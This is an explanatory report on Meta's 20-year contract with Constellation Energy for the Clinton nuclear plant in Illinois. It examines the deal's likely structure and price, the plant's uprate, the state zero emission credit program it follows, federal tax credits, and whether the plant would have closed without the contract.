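# The 2025 agreement between Constellation Energy and Meta for the Clinton nuclear plant

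## What did Meta agree to buy from the Clinton plant?

On 3 June 2025, Constellation Energy, the largest operator of nuclear plants in the United States, and Meta, the parent company of Facebook, announced a 20-year contract for the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in central Illinois. The contract begins in June 2027, just after a ten-year state program supporting the plant ends. Meta wants clean energy to offset the electricity its operations use, including the data centers behind its artificial intelligence work. The plant will keep supplying the regional grid rather than sending power directly to Meta, and Meta will gain the right to count the plant's carbon-free generation toward its own consumption. The companies have not published the price, so outsiders have had to infer some of what Meta is paying for.

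### The plant and its owner

Constellation, based in Baltimore, listed full or part ownership of 14 working nuclear stations with 25 reactors in its annual report for 2025. In January 2026 it bought Calpine, which runs mostly gas-fired plants. Clinton has one reactor, while most of Constellation's stations have two. The plant stands on Clinton Lake, about six miles east of the city of Clinton, according to the Federal Register (2025). In its boiling water reactor, heat from the nuclear fuel boils water inside the reactor vessel, and the steam drives a turbine connected to a generator. The plant entered commercial operation in 1987 and has a capacity of 1,092 megawatts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC grants Clinton and Dresden license renewals* (2025).

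Megawatts (MW) measure the rate at which a plant generates electricity, and megawatt-hours (MWh) measure the total amount it generates. Running at 1,092 MW, Clinton produces 1,092 MWh in an hour and would produce about 9.6 million MWh in a full year. It came very close to that in 2024, but produced only about 8.3 million MWh in 2025 because its output fell sharply for several weeks in September and October. The 1,121 MW in the announcement is the rate at which the plant should eventually generate. The number of megawatt-hours Meta's contract covers in a given year will depend on how long the reactor runs.

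### How Clinton earns its income

Clinton is a merchant plant, so Constellation depends on what it can sell. It cannot recover the plant's costs through customers' rates, as the owner of a plant regulated by a state commission usually can.

The Clinton plant has three things to sell. The first is electricity, which it sells in a wholesale market where prices change through the day. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs that market, and its territory includes central and southern Illinois; the Chicago area belongs to a neighboring operator, PJM. The second is capacity, for which a plant is paid to be available to generate. Capacity prices can change sharply. MISO's April 2025 auction set a price of $666.50 per megawatt-day, up from $30 a year earlier, according to Energy Connects' *Meta’s Deal for Nuclear Power Is Likely Cheaper Than Microsoft’s, Jefferies Says* (2025).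 At the higher price, 1,000 MW of accepted capacity would earn $666,500 a day.

The remaining product is the clean energy attribute, the right to claim that a given megawatt-hour came from a carbon-free source. An owner can sell this right separately from the electricity. A registry tracks the attributes, and a buyer who wants to make the claim "retires" them there so that nobody else can use them. Until May 2027, Illinois utilities pay for Clinton's carbon-free generation through zero emission credits (ZECs). After that, the attributes go to Meta.

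Owners of merchant plants can protect themselves against falling prices by selling power in advance, but seldom for very long. Constellation mainly hedges the next three years, and its commercial and industrial power customers sign contracts that average about two years, whereas the Meta agreement lasts 20 years.

### Output, attributes, or both

Constellation (2025) described a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a plant's output or rights attached to it. The agreement runs for 20 years, covers 1,121 MW and includes a 30 MW increase in the plant's capacity. Meta's head of global energy, Urvi Parekh, tied the purchase to the company's "AI ambitions". Constellation also cited Meta's commitment to match all of its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. To do this, Meta adds up the electricity it uses and acquires clean attributes to cover the total, so it needs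 more attributes as its consumption grows. Meta has reported matching its use since 2020, with contracts for more than 12,000 MW of mainly renewable projects, according to Power Magazine's *Constellation Outlines Nuclear Expansion Plans at Clinton Site as Meta Partnership Strengthens*.

Meta gave a further reason, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal*. People in the nuclear industry had told the company that existing plants could not stay open indefinitely without partners to help extend their licenses and add capacity. Meta presented the contract as that kind of help.

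It is unclear exactly what Meta agreed to buy, because Constellation described the purchase in two ways in the same press release. It first described a contract "for the output" of the plant, which would normally include the electricity. Further down, it wrote that Meta "is purchasing the plant's clean energy attributes", which are only the right to claim the electricity as clean.

The trade publication Utility Dive called the contract a virtual PPA, meaning that the electricity still goes to the grid and the buyer takes no physical delivery. The law firm Foley & Lardner likewise wrote in *Constellation and Meta PPA* that Meta buys the attributes, not the energy to power its data centers directly. Constellation spokesperson Paul Adams told Utility Dive that the deal needed no state or federal regulatory approval, in part because it did not redirect any power. The consultancy ClearView Energy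 Partners suspected that this was part of the deal's appeal. Regulators had resisted plans to build data centers beside nuclear plants and divert the plants' output to them, and a virtual contract avoids that opposition.

The term "virtual" doesn't specify how payments work. Many virtual PPAs use a fixed price. Suppose Meta and Constellation had agreed on $75 per MWh. When the market price is $50, Constellation sells the electricity at that price and Meta pays it the other $25. When the market price is $90, Constellation pays Meta $15. Constellation receives $75 either way, and Meta gets the attributes and a hedge against high electricity prices. The companies could instead have agreed on a simple sale of attributes at, say, $20 per MWh. Constellation would then receive $70 when the market price is $50 and $110 when it is $90, and would carry the market risk for 20 years. Meta's clean energy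 claim would be the same under both arrangements.

Constellation's later statements do not make clear which of these it signed. Its results for the second quarter of 2025 mention the "full output" of Clinton, and its 2026 sustainability report also uses "output" (Constellation, 2026). The annual report is more telling. It says that Microsoft, which has a contract for a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, will buy "energy, capacity and emissions-free attributes", but for Meta it mentions only "the output of Clinton". The same report mentions both "bundled and unbundled" long-term nuclear agreements, so the company evidently sells attributes both with and without energy and capacity.

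Constellation's earnings calls add a little evidence. In the August 2025 call, *CEG Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), chief executive Joseph Dominguez spoke of the "offtake" of Clinton and warned that the company keeps some terms confidential even after a deal closes. A Morgan Stanley analyst referred in passing to the Clinton deal as virtual, and Dominguez answered without correcting him. In the March 2026 call, *CEG Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Dominguez explained that business customers typically buy energy and attributes from Constellation and get their capacity from the market. On the same call, chief financial officer Shane Smith counted long-term contracts among the company's predictable "base" earnings. That classification fits a fixed price somewhat better than a sale of attributes alone, though steady payments for attributes could also be predictable.

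Meta most likely agreed to a fixed-price virtual PPA that covers every megawatt-hour Clinton generates, under which Meta keeps only the attributes. This is an inference, but it would explain why Constellation uses both words. Constellation's public descriptions omit the price, any yearly increase in it, the settlement formula, the treatment of capacity payments, and what either side owes if the reactor runs less than planned or closes early.

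### What Meta might be paying

The only public figures for the price are analysts' estimates, including two from the investment bank Jefferies. On the day of the announcement, Energy Connects reported that Jefferies analyst Paul Zimbardo put the price at about $80 per MWh, based on Constellation's guidance to investors. About a week later, Utility Dive cited a Jefferies estimate of around $70. The two estimates are closer than they look, because in the later article Jefferies placed the likely value between $70 and the $80 to $88 that Constellation had indicated for future contracts with grid-connected customers. Asked about the price, Dominguez said only that the contracts reflect "the fair price of reliable clean energy".

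Jefferies also put the $70 figure roughly $20 above the combined market value of energy and capacity in Illinois from 2028, which implies a market value of about $50. If Clinton generates 9 million MWh in a year, $70 per MWh comes to $630 million and the $20 premium to $180 million. Under a fixed-price virtual PPA, the $180 million is the better guide to Meta's net cost in a year when market prices match Jefferies' expectations. The bank also put Meta's price as much as $15 above that of regional wind contracts, so Meta was apparently willing to pay extra for a plant that runs day and night.

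Estimates for Microsoft's contract are higher. Morgan Stanley put the price at $98 per MWh, while Jefferies put it at no less than $110 in one report and as much as $115 in another. Zimbardo's explanation was that Three Mile Island has to be restarted. Its owner shut the reactor in 2019, and restarting it will cost an estimated $1.6 billion, while Clinton is already running. Utility Dive also reported an explanation from Jefferies and ClearView, that Meta pays less because it takes no physical power. This is a less convincing reason for the gap with Microsoft than the restart cost, since the same article describes Microsoft's contract as virtual too.

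### The extra 30 megawatts

The contract covers 1,121 MW, nearly all of it from equipment that already exists. The plant's present capacity is 1,092 MW, and the rest comes from a 30 MW uprate, a change that lets an existing reactor produce more power. The figures are off by one megawatt because of rounding. Adams told Utility Dive that the uprate has two stages.

Constellation will begin with the high-pressure steam turbine, which it plans to modify by the end of 2027. A more efficient turbine generates more electricity from the same steam, so the reactor doesn't have to produce more heat.

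The next stage, due in 2029, is called "measurement uncertainty recapture". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits the heat that a reactor may produce, and Clinton's limit is 3,473 MW of thermal power. Operators calculate this heat from measurements, chiefly of the flow and temperature of the water entering the reactor, and every instrument has some error. Safety studies have traditionally allowed for this error by assuming that a reactor might be running 2 percent above its licensed limit. If an operator installs better flow meters and can show that the error is only, for example, 0.4 percent, the NRC can raise the licensed limit by the remaining 1.6 percent without changing the worst case that the safety studies cover.

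At Clinton, a 1.6 percent increase would add about 56 MW of heat, or about 17 MW of electricity. The turbine would then have to supply the other 13 MW or so, though Constellation has not published the split.

The full 1,121 MW will therefore not be available when the contract starts in June 2027, and even the turbine stage may not be finished by then. Clinton's monthly generation fell steeply in the autumns of 2021, 2023 and 2025, which fits a plant that refuels every two years, so the next refueling outage would be in autumn 2027. If Constellation does the turbine work during that outage, the plant will start the contract at about its present capacity.

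The measurement stage needs a license amendment from the NRC, and no public filing yet links one to Clinton. Nuclear News' *Constellation, Walmart sign PPA for Dresden* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the NRC's calendar listed four expected applications from Constellation for uprates of this type, all in the first half of 2027 and all for plants the company had not named. One could be for Clinton, and two could be for the reactors at Dresden, another Illinois station where the company also plans a small uprate.

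Power Magazine reported that Constellation expects the uprate to qualify for a federal tax credit for new clean generation, which would supplement the money from Meta. In its August 2025 call, Constellation said it expected a 10 percent bonus on the credit for all its uprate projects.

### Jobs and taxes

Constellation wrote in its release that the deal would preserve 1,100 local jobs and that it directly employs just over 530 people at Clinton. The other 570 or so may include contractors, or jobs at businesses that depend on the plant's spending. Constellation did not define these jobs in the release or explain how it counted them, so the 1,100 figure is best treated as the company's estimate.

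Constellation said the deal will "deliver" $13.5 million in annual tax revenue, but elsewhere in the release it said the plant already contributes that sum each year. Constellation's *Central Illinois Rallies to Celebrate a New Era* (2025) also lists it as a current contribution. Neither the jobs nor the taxes are new, so they are benefits of the contract only to the extent that Clinton would otherwise have closed. The only new commitment to the community is $1 million in charitable giving over five years, starting in 2026.

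### Plans for another reactor

The announcement also mentioned a possible new reactor at the site. The published terms do not commit Meta to buy power from it, and Constellation has not committed to building it.

Constellation holds an early site permit from the NRC for Clinton. *Industry Guideline for Implementing the Requirements of 10 CFR Part 52* (2025), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, explains that such permits "pre-approve" a location for a possible future plant. They do not authorize construction, so Energy Connects overstates the permit's effect when it reports that Clinton "already has federal approval for a second unit". The permit dates from March 2007 and allows for up to 6,800 MW of thermal power, nearly twice the heat of the existing reactor. It expires on 15 March 2027, but the NRC has agreed to accept a renewal application as late as 45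 days before then, giving Constellation until the end of January, according to Power Magazine. In August 2025 the company was deciding whether to extend the permit or apply for a new construction permit. Dominguez told investors that month that he expected to get to new reactors eventually but could not yet give a cost or a date.

Illinois has since removed one obstacle, a ban on new large reactors dating from the late 1980s. The state law ending the ban took effect on 1 June 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors*. Governor JB Pritzker's administration then asked developers to come forward, and Constellation was among those that formally expressed interest in building in the state, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Several developers look to build more nuclear in Illinois* (2026). In August 2026, however, Dominguez was still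 waiting to see what Illinois would offer. He recommended New York's approach as a model but said that even there no investment in a new reactor was imminent, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026).

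## How did Illinois support Clinton, and what does Meta's contract replace?

By the time Meta's contract begins, Illinois electricity customers will have supported Clinton for ten years through zero emission credits (ZECs). Constellation wrote in its June 2025 announcement that the contract "essentially replaces" the ZEC program. This is accurate about the timing and the product, since Meta will buy the same clean energy attributes that Illinois utilities buy now, but less accurate about the money. Illinois designed the credits to lose value when electricity prices rise, and in the program's last year a new credit is worth about a dollar, while Meta appears to be paying far more.

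### The closure plan and the law that followed

In 2016 Exelon, which owned Clinton before spinning off its power plants as Constellation, announced that it would close Clinton and Quad Cities, a two-reactor station in northwestern Illinois. Exelon reported that the two plants had lost more than $800 million. Wholesale electricity prices had been falling, and merchant plants, which sell power at market prices, had no regulated rates to cover the shortfall.

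In May 2014 the Illinois House asked four state agencies what would happen if nuclear plants closed early. One of them was the Illinois Power Agency, which plans electricity purchases on behalf of the state's utilities. The four agencies' joint report, in January 2015, discussed three plants at risk, Clinton, Quad Cities and Byron, according to the Illinois Power Agency's *Carbon Mitigation Credits and CEJA's Support for At-Risk Nuclear Plants*. Legislators then spent almost two years on competing proposals before they passed the Future Energy Jobs Act. The governor signed it in December 2016, and it took effect on 1 June 2017.

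Before the act, wind and solar plants could sell renewable energy credits to Illinois utilities, but nuclear plants could not, because Illinois law does not count nuclear power as renewable. The act created a separate credit for nuclear generation, with one ZEC for each megawatt-hour. It required the state's two big utilities, Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) in the north and Ameren Illinois in the center and south, to buy credits equal to about 16 percent of the electricity they had delivered in 2014. A third utility, MidAmerican, buys a small number. The three utilities have a combined target of about 20.1 million credits a year, and they recover the cost from all their customers, including those who buy their electricity from another supplier.

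Opponents challenged the program in two federal lawsuits, arguing that Illinois was interfering with interstate commerce and with federal authority over wholesale electricity markets. A district court dismissed both lawsuits, an appeals court upheld the dismissals, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### How Illinois chose Clinton

The act let any nuclear plant connected to MISO or PJM apply, even one outside Illinois. It did not name Clinton or Quad Cities. Because the law fixed the price of the credits, applicants competed on public benefit.

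The state scored each reactor on four pollutants: carbon dioxide, sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particulate matter. For each one, it estimated how much harm Illinois would suffer if coal and gas plants replaced the reactor's output, and awarded up to 25 points. It then multiplied the total by an "economic stress multiplier", the reactor's operating cost per MWh divided by its expected market revenue per MWh, which was about $31.40. A reactor that cost $40 per MWh to run would have scored roughly a quarter higher as a result, while one that cost less than its expected revenue would have scored lower. The method therefore favored plants whose closure was likely and would harm Illinois.

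Clinton and both Quad Cities reactors won contracts. The Illinois Commerce Commission, the state's utility regulator, approved the selection on 25 January 2018, according to its *Public Notice of Successful Bidders and Average Prices* (2018). The contracts apply retroactively to generation from 1 June 2017 and run until 31 May 2027.

The commission's estimates imply that it expected the winning plants to supply about 20.5 million credits a year. That matches Clinton's output plus three quarters of the output of Quad Cities, the share Exelon owned (MidAmerican owned the rest). On those figures, Clinton supplies a little over 40 percent of the credits.

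### How the price works

Legislators wanted the credits to help the plants when electricity was cheap without overpaying them when it was expensive. They set the price by formula:

ZEC price = social cost of carbon − (market price index − $31.40)

The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the damage done by emitting carbon dioxide. The act set it at $16.50 per MWh of clean generation, based on a federal estimate from August 2016, and raised it by $1 a year from 2023. The market price index is an estimate of what a MWh of electricity and the associated capacity will be worth in the coming year. The baseline of $31.40 is the index's value for the year to May 2016, when the plants were in trouble.

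The credit equals the social cost of carbon unless the index rises above $31.40. The credit then falls by the amount of the excess, but never below zero.

For the final year, from June 2026 to May 2027, the Illinois Power Agency's *Zero Emission Standard Final Payment Calculation Notice* (2026) gives an energy price of $41.39 per MWh. The agency added $6.86 for capacity in PJM and $2.63 for capacity in MISO, making the index $50.88, which is $19.48 above the baseline. The social cost of carbon has reached $20.50, so each credit is worth $20.50 − $19.48 = $1.02.

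The price has moved a great deal over the life of the program:

| Year (June to May) | Social cost of carbon | Reduction for market prices | ZEC price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | $16.50 | none | $16.50 |
| 2023–24 | $17.50 | $17.20 | $0.30 |
| 2024–25 | $18.50 | $9.12 | $9.38 |
| 2025–26 | $19.50 | $18.33 | $1.17 |
| 2026–27 | $20.50 | $19.48 | $1.02 |

In its annual report, the Illinois Power Agency (2026) attributed the fall from $9.38 to $1.17 mainly to higher capacity prices in PJM and MISO.

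The formula works much like a price floor. Under the 2026–27 terms, each dollar's rise in the index between $31.40 and $51.90 per MWh would reduce the credit by a dollar, so a plant that earned exactly the index price would receive a total of $51.90 per MWh throughout that range. Above $51.90, the credit would disappear and the plant would keep the whole market price.

The price Clinton earns differs somewhat from the index price, because the energy part of the index comes from northern Illinois, in PJM, and only half of the capacity part comes from MISO, where Clinton sells its power. The agency called the adjustment "a rough proxy for market conditions" in its *Zero Emission Standard Procurement Plan* (2017). If prices rose around Chicago but not in central Illinois, Clinton's credit would shrink even though its other income had not risen.

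### The spending cap and postponed payments

The act also limits how much customers can pay in a year. The cap is 1.65 percent of the average price per kilowatt-hour that customers paid in the year ending May 2009, multiplied by the electricity delivered in the previous year. For ComEd this is 0.195 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $169 million in 2026–27. Ameren's cap is about $59 million and MidAmerican's about $0.2 million, for a total of roughly $228 million. The total changes with electricity use, and the agency has elsewhere put it at about $235 million.

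In the program's first year, 20.1 million credits at $16.50 each cost about $332 million, $97 million more than the $235 million cap allowed. The plants still had to deliver the credits, but the utilities could postpone part of the payment until a year with room under the cap.

The agency keeps separate accounts for two kinds of leftover credit. "Unpaid contractual volume" consists of credits within the annual target that the utilities could not afford under the cap. "Banked" credits are those the plants generate beyond the target, which can also fill a gap if the plants fall short in a later year. When there is room under the cap, the utilities pay for the current year's credits first, then the unpaid volume, then the banked credits. (Constellation seems to use "banked" more loosely, for any credit from an earlier year.)

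Older credits keep the price of the year the plant delivered them. A utility that pays for a 2017–18 credit in 2026 still pays $16.50, even though a new credit is worth $1.02.

As a result, ZEC payments can still be large in a year when the price is very low. In 2023–24 the price was $0.30, so a full year's target of credits cost about $6 million. The cap that year was about $224 million (Illinois Power Agency, *Zero Emission Standard Final Payment Calculation Notice*, 2023), so up to $218 million was left for older credits.

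Something similar happened in 2025. Constellation's *Form 10-Q* (2025) reports that ZEC revenue in the Midwest was $175 million higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, mainly because of credits delivered in previous years. The average price of new credits also rose, from $3.33 to $6.64, but on about 5 million credits that would explain only some $17 million of the increase. The rest is consistent with the cap, since the price fell to $1.17 on 1 June 2025, which freed around $200 million for older credits.

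For 2026–27, a full target of new credits will cost about $20.5 million, leaving more than $200 million available for older unpaid credits. The agency did not list the remaining older credits in its notice, so total payments could range from about $20 million to the full $228 million. Any credits still unpaid when the contracts end will probably stay unpaid, because the agency reads the law as ruling out later payments.

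### Does the contract replace the credits?

Meta's contract directly replaces one part of the Illinois program, the purchase of Clinton's clean-energy attributes. Three utilities bought these with their customers' money under the ten-year program, and Meta will buy them under a 20-year contract.

Meta's payments will probably behave differently from the ZEC payments, though this depends on the contract's unpublished terms. The table below compares the ZEC formula for 2026–27, without the spending cap, with an assumed fixed price from Meta of $70 per MWh, the lower of the two Jefferies estimates. It also assumes that Meta's price covers electricity, capacity and attributes together, and that Clinton earns the same market price as the index.

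| Market value per MWh | ZEC payment | Clinton's total with ZECs | Meta's payment | Clinton's total with Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $20.50 | $50.50 | $40 | $70 |
| $40 | $11.90 | $51.90 | $30 | $70 |
| $50 | $1.90 | $51.90 | $20 | $70 |
| $70 | $0 | $70 | $0 | $70 |
| $90 | $0 | $90 | −$20 | $70 |

Both arrangements pay more when the market is weak. The ZEC program protects Clinton's income at a much lower level but lets Constellation keep everything above it. A fixed price of $70 would give Clinton a higher and steadier income but pass the benefit of very high prices to Meta. If Meta is instead buying only the attributes for a set sum, its payment, unlike ZEC payments, would not change with the market.

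The payments differ more clearly in size. Jefferies' estimated premium of $20 per MWh comes to about $180 million a year on 9 million MWh, while the same number of new ZECs at $1.02 would bring in about $9 million. Both figures are based on a market value of around $50 per MWh, so different price assumptions don't explain the gap.

That comparison somewhat understates the ZEC payments because some were postponed, but Meta's estimated premium is larger even when those are included. The cap applies to old and new credits together, so if Clinton receives 43 percent of the money, in line with its share of the credits, the program could pay it at most about $98 million in 2026–27. Even in 2017–18, when 9 million credits were nominally worth almost $150 million, a $235 million cap would have limited Clinton's share to about $100 million.

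The $180 million figure depends on estimates. If market prices were $10 higher than Jefferies expected, the premium under a fixed $70 price would halve to $90 million. Still, Jefferies' estimate would have to be well off before the contract was worth as little to Constellation as the new credits are today, so for the company the contract is better described as an improvement on the ZEC program than as a replacement for it.

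### What customers stop paying

Under the cap, a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a month would pay at most about $1.95 toward ZECs as a ComEd customer, or $1.78 as an Ameren customer. ComEd's customers pay about 74 percent of the program's total cost in 2026–27, even though Clinton is in Ameren's part of the state.

These payments would have ended even without Meta's contract, because the ZEC contracts expire on 31 May 2027 and the act's ZEC provisions lapse on 1 January 2028. Constellation can fairly say that Meta's contract supports Clinton without money from Illinois customers, but it could save them money only if Illinois would otherwise have created a new program. That is possible, since New York approved a 20-year extension of its own ZEC program in January 2026, as Constellation noted in its annual report for 2025.

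Illinois utilities have been retiring Clinton's credits to meet a state requirement, so the plant's clean generation has counted toward the electricity their customers use. Customers will also lose that benefit when the program ends, because Meta will own the attributes and the utilities will no longer be able to claim the output as clean.

### The credits that pay customers back

Illinois supported three more nuclear plants through a different design. Under the Climate and Equitable Jobs Act of 2021, ComEd buys "carbon mitigation credits" from Braidwood, Byron and Dresden for five years, from June 2022 to May 2027. Clinton was not eligible because the law covers only plants in PJM.

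Each of these credits is worth a fixed bid price minus the market value of energy and capacity. The bid price was $33.50 per MWh in 2025–26. In a month when energy and capacity were worth $25, ComEd's customers would pay Constellation $8.50 per MWh. At $45, the result would be negative, so Constellation would pay the customers $11.50 per MWh. The price of a ZEC, by contrast, can fall to zero but not below. The newer formula also counts federal tax credits as plant revenue, so their value goes back to customers too.

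This has worked out very well for customers because prices have been so high. By April 2026 they had paid $795 million since 2022 and received more than $2.6 billion, according to Dougherty's *High energy prices, federal dollars turn nuke subsidies into ratepayer relief*. Part of the money they are receiving in 2026 comes from $803 million in federal tax credits that the three plants earned for 2024.

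If Meta did agree to a fixed price, its contract resembles these credits more than the ZECs it follows. Constellation would again give up income above a set level in exchange for protection below it. But that level would be about twice as high, and in years when electricity is expensive, the excess would go to Meta instead of Illinois customers.

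## Would Clinton have closed without Meta?

Clinton probably would not have closed in 2027 without Meta. Electricity prices had recovered by the time Meta signed, a federal tax credit partly protects existing reactors against low prices until the end of 2032, and other large companies were looking for nuclear power. Closure after 2032 is harder to rule out, and the 20-year commitment matters most for that period. Constellation does not publish Clinton's operating costs, so outsiders can only estimate how close the plant was to losing money.

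### The case for Meta, and the doubts

Clinton and Quad Cities lost $800 million between 2009 and 2016, before the state intervened, according to McQueen's *Nuclear Power in Illinois*. Exelon sold roughly 20 million MWh a year from the two stations, so the loss averaged between $5 and $6 per MWh. Clinton's state credits end on 31 May 2027, and its original operating license was due to expire six weeks earlier, on 17 April 2027.

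Constellation therefore had to spend money on a 20-year extension just as its state support was running out. Constellation's *NRC Renews Operating Licenses for Clinton & Dresden* (2025) puts the cost of relicensing the two plants, including new equipment, at more than $370 million. An owner recovers such spending over decades, but Constellation normally sells its power only a few years ahead. Meta's commitment to buy until 2047 removes much of the risk that Constellation won't recover the money. The American Nuclear Society wrote that the contract had "significantly bolstered" Clinton's once uncertain viability.

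Constellation has also linked relicensing to assured income in New York. After the state extended its credits for nuclear plants, the company applied to renew the licenses of two reactors there and presented the applications as evidence that the state's program was working (Constellation, 2026).

Two electricity experts who spoke to Utility Dive in June 2025 were less sure that Meta had saved Clinton. Charles Hua, who runs the advocacy group PowerLines, thought "saved" might be "a strong word". Tremaine Phillips, a former Michigan utility regulator, expected that a merchant plant like Clinton would have reached a deal "with someone, somewhere". If they are right, Clinton could have survived on market income alone or with a different long-term customer.

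### What the license renewal proves

Constellation applied to renew Clinton's license on 14 February 2024, according to the NRC (2024), almost 16 months before it announced the Meta contract. The NRC granted the renewal on 16 December 2025, and the license now runs until 17 April 2047. (If Meta's contract lasts exactly 20 years from 1 June 2027, its final six weeks fall after that date.)

Constellation applied to renew the plant's license before it had a contract with Meta, but that doesn't show it had decided to keep the plant running. The NRC's review took 22 months, so the company had to apply long before it could know what electricity would be worth in 2027. Applying was a sensible precaution, because Constellation would have had to stop the reactor without a renewed license, however high prices were, and could still close the plant after renewal if prices were low.

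When Constellation applied to renew Clinton's license, it wrote that policy and market conditions would "ultimately determine how long the plant operates". The NRC doesn't judge whether a plant is needed or profitable. In its environmental review, it considered whether the harm from renewal would be great enough to make "preserving the option" unreasonable (*Constellation Energy Generation, LLC; Clinton Power Station, Unit 1; License Renewal*, 2025). Even after the renewal, Constellation described operation as "contingent on each plant's financial viability".

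Other owners have closed plants with many years left on a renewed license. Dominion shut Kewaunee, a single-reactor merchant plant in Wisconsin, in 2013, two years after the NRC extended its license to 2033. Exelon shut its reactor at Three Mile Island in 2019 with a license valid until 2034. Both companies gave financial reasons.

### What Clinton could earn in the market

Clinton's market income has risen a great deal since 2016, though part of it is volatile. The capacity price of $666.50 per megawatt-day from MISO's April 2025 auction applied only to the summer. The full-year average for Clinton's part of MISO was $217, up from about $20 the year before. For a plant that runs around the clock, that is worth about $9 per MWh.

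Capacity prices then fell in the 2026 auction. The final ZEC calculation includes MISO capacity at half weight, as $2.63 per MWh. The full value is therefore $5.26 per MWh, which implies an average capacity price of about $126 per megawatt-day for 2026–27.

The Illinois Power Agency's energy price for northern Illinois is $41.39 per MWh. Adding $5.26 per MWh gives Clinton a market income of about $47 per MWh, or roughly $420 million a year on 9 million MWh. Jefferies' estimate for 2028 onward is similar, at about $50 per MWh.

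It is hard to tell whether $47 covers Clinton's costs. Adding the average loss of $5 to $6 to the ZEC formula's $31.40 baseline suggests the two stations needed about $37 to break even in 2016. Clinton probably needed more, because a single reactor usually costs more per MWh than a pair that shares staff and services. If costs had risen with general inflation since 2016, $37 would have become about $50, but the Nuclear Energy Institute's surveys show costs across the US fleet have risen less than inflation. Clinton may therefore be roughly breaking even or making a modest profit at 2026–27 prices. That is a much stronger position than in 2016, but it leaves little room for prices to fall.

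### The federal tax credit

Congress added some protection in 2022 with a tax credit for existing reactors, in section 45U of the Internal Revenue Code. For a plant that meets the law's wage rules, the credit per MWh is:

credit = $15 − 80% × (receipts per MWh − $25)

The credit cannot exceed $15, and it is zero once receipts reach $43.75. The $15 and $25 are the original amounts, which the law adjusts for inflation.

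| Receipts per MWh | Federal credit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15 | $35 |
| $30 | $11 | $41 |
| $40 | $3 | $43 |
| $50 | $0 | $50 |

When prices are between $25 and $43.75, a plant loses only 20 cents of income for each dollar that prices fall. At the prices expected for 2027, Clinton would receive little or nothing from the credit, but if prices returned to their 2016 levels, they would hurt the plant far less than they did then.

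The credit is not available for tax years beginning after 31 December 2032, so it covers only the first five and a half years of Meta's contract. For the remaining 14-plus years, Clinton would have had no federal protection against a long slump in power prices.

Meta's payments may also reduce the credit. The statute counts receipts from the plant's electricity and from services or products provided "in conjunction with" it. If the contract fixes Constellation's price at $70 and all of it counts, Clinton would get no credit in any year. At a market price of $30, for example, Constellation would receive $40 from Meta but lose an $11 federal credit, so the contract would partly replace federal support as well as the state's. The statute does not specifically mention separate sales of attributes or the settlement payments in a virtual PPA, so whether they count is open to dispute.

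### Would another buyer have appeared?

Later contracts support Phillips's view. Nuclear News reported that in the second quarter of 2026, Constellation signed long-term agreements for about 920 MW of nuclear power, roughly 890 MW of it from existing generation. Walmart was the only customer it named. In October 2026, Google agreed to buy 2,700 MW from Constellation's fleet in PJM for 15 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026).

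Clinton is in MISO, so a buyer that wanted power in PJM might not have chosen it, but there is demand in MISO too. World Nuclear News reported that the software company Oracle plans to subscribe to part of the output of Point Beach in Wisconsin, subject to state approval, and that an agreement with Google underpins the planned restart of Duane Arnold in Iowa.

These deals came after Meta's, so Constellation could not have counted on them when planning for 2027. But they suggest that it would have had a good chance of finding another customer, perhaps at a lower price or for a shorter term. So even if Clinton needed a long-term contract to survive, it might not have needed one from Meta.

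### Quad Cities after 2027

Quad Cities is a useful comparison because it loses its ZECs on the same day as Clinton. For 16 months after the Meta announcement, it had no publicly announced long-term buyer, yet Constellation did not announce plans to close it.

Google's October 2026 agreement will fund 450 MW of new capacity at Quad Cities and three other Illinois stations, according to Crain's, as quoted in Miller's *Roundup* (2026). Some of the 2,700 MW that Google is buying from existing plants may also come from Quad Cities, but the announced terms refer to the PJM fleet, not to particular stations. A conditional federal loan of up to $5 billion could help Constellation pay for upgrades at Quad Cities and Clinton but does not commit it to any single project, according to World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026).

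Quad Cities can run until 14 December 2032 under its present licenses, according to QCBJ's *NRC renews Constellation's licenses for Clinton and Dresden*. (Utility Dive's article gave 2029 and 2031, which were Dresden's dates.) In the spring of 2026, Constellation's *Nuclear License Renewal* covered renewals at other plants but mentioned no application for Quad Cities. The company seems to be considering renewal. Murphy and Chang (2026) studied the effects of an extension for Constellation in *Economic Impacts of Relicensing the Quad Cities Clean Energy Center*. Even in their closure scenario, the plant runs until the end of 2032, more than five years after the credits end.

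The Quad Cities case is evidence that losing ZECs does not force a nuclear plant to close at current prices. It is weaker evidence about Clinton, which has one reactor instead of two and needed a new license five years sooner. Quad Cities also earns more for capacity. The Illinois Power Agency's figures for 2026–27 imply capacity revenue of $13.72 per MWh in PJM, compared with $5.26 in MISO, Clinton's market, although MidAmerican sells its quarter of Quad Cities' capacity in MISO.

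### What closure would cost

The most detailed estimates of what Illinois would lose if Clinton closed come from the Brattle Group, a consulting firm that studied the plant for Constellation. In *Economic Impacts of Relicensing the Clinton Clean Energy Center (CCEC)*, Murphy and Chang compared running the plant until 2046 with retiring it in 2026, which they treated as the end of its original license.

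They first used a model called gridSIM to work out which power plants companies would build and run across MISO and PJM in each case, given expected demand, reliability requirements and state climate policies. They then put the resulting changes in electricity prices and investment, along with the jobs and spending lost at Clinton, into REMI, a model of the regional economy.

According to Brattle, closing Clinton would add about 34 million metric tons of carbon dioxide over 20 years and reduce Illinois's GDP by an average of $765 million a year. The state would also lose an average of 1,100 jobs, 600 of them at the plant. Constellation probably took the 1,100 jobs in its announcement from this estimate. The GDP figure is in nominal dollars, so inflation makes the losses in later years look larger.

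The emissions estimate depends on what replaces Clinton. In the model, gas plants replace almost all of its generation at first, and renewables take over later. All of the new gas generation is outside Illinois because of the state's climate law. Over the whole period, closure adds an average of 1.7 million tons of emissions a year, or about 0.21 tons for each MWh Clinton would have produced. An efficient gas plant emits around twice as much per MWh.

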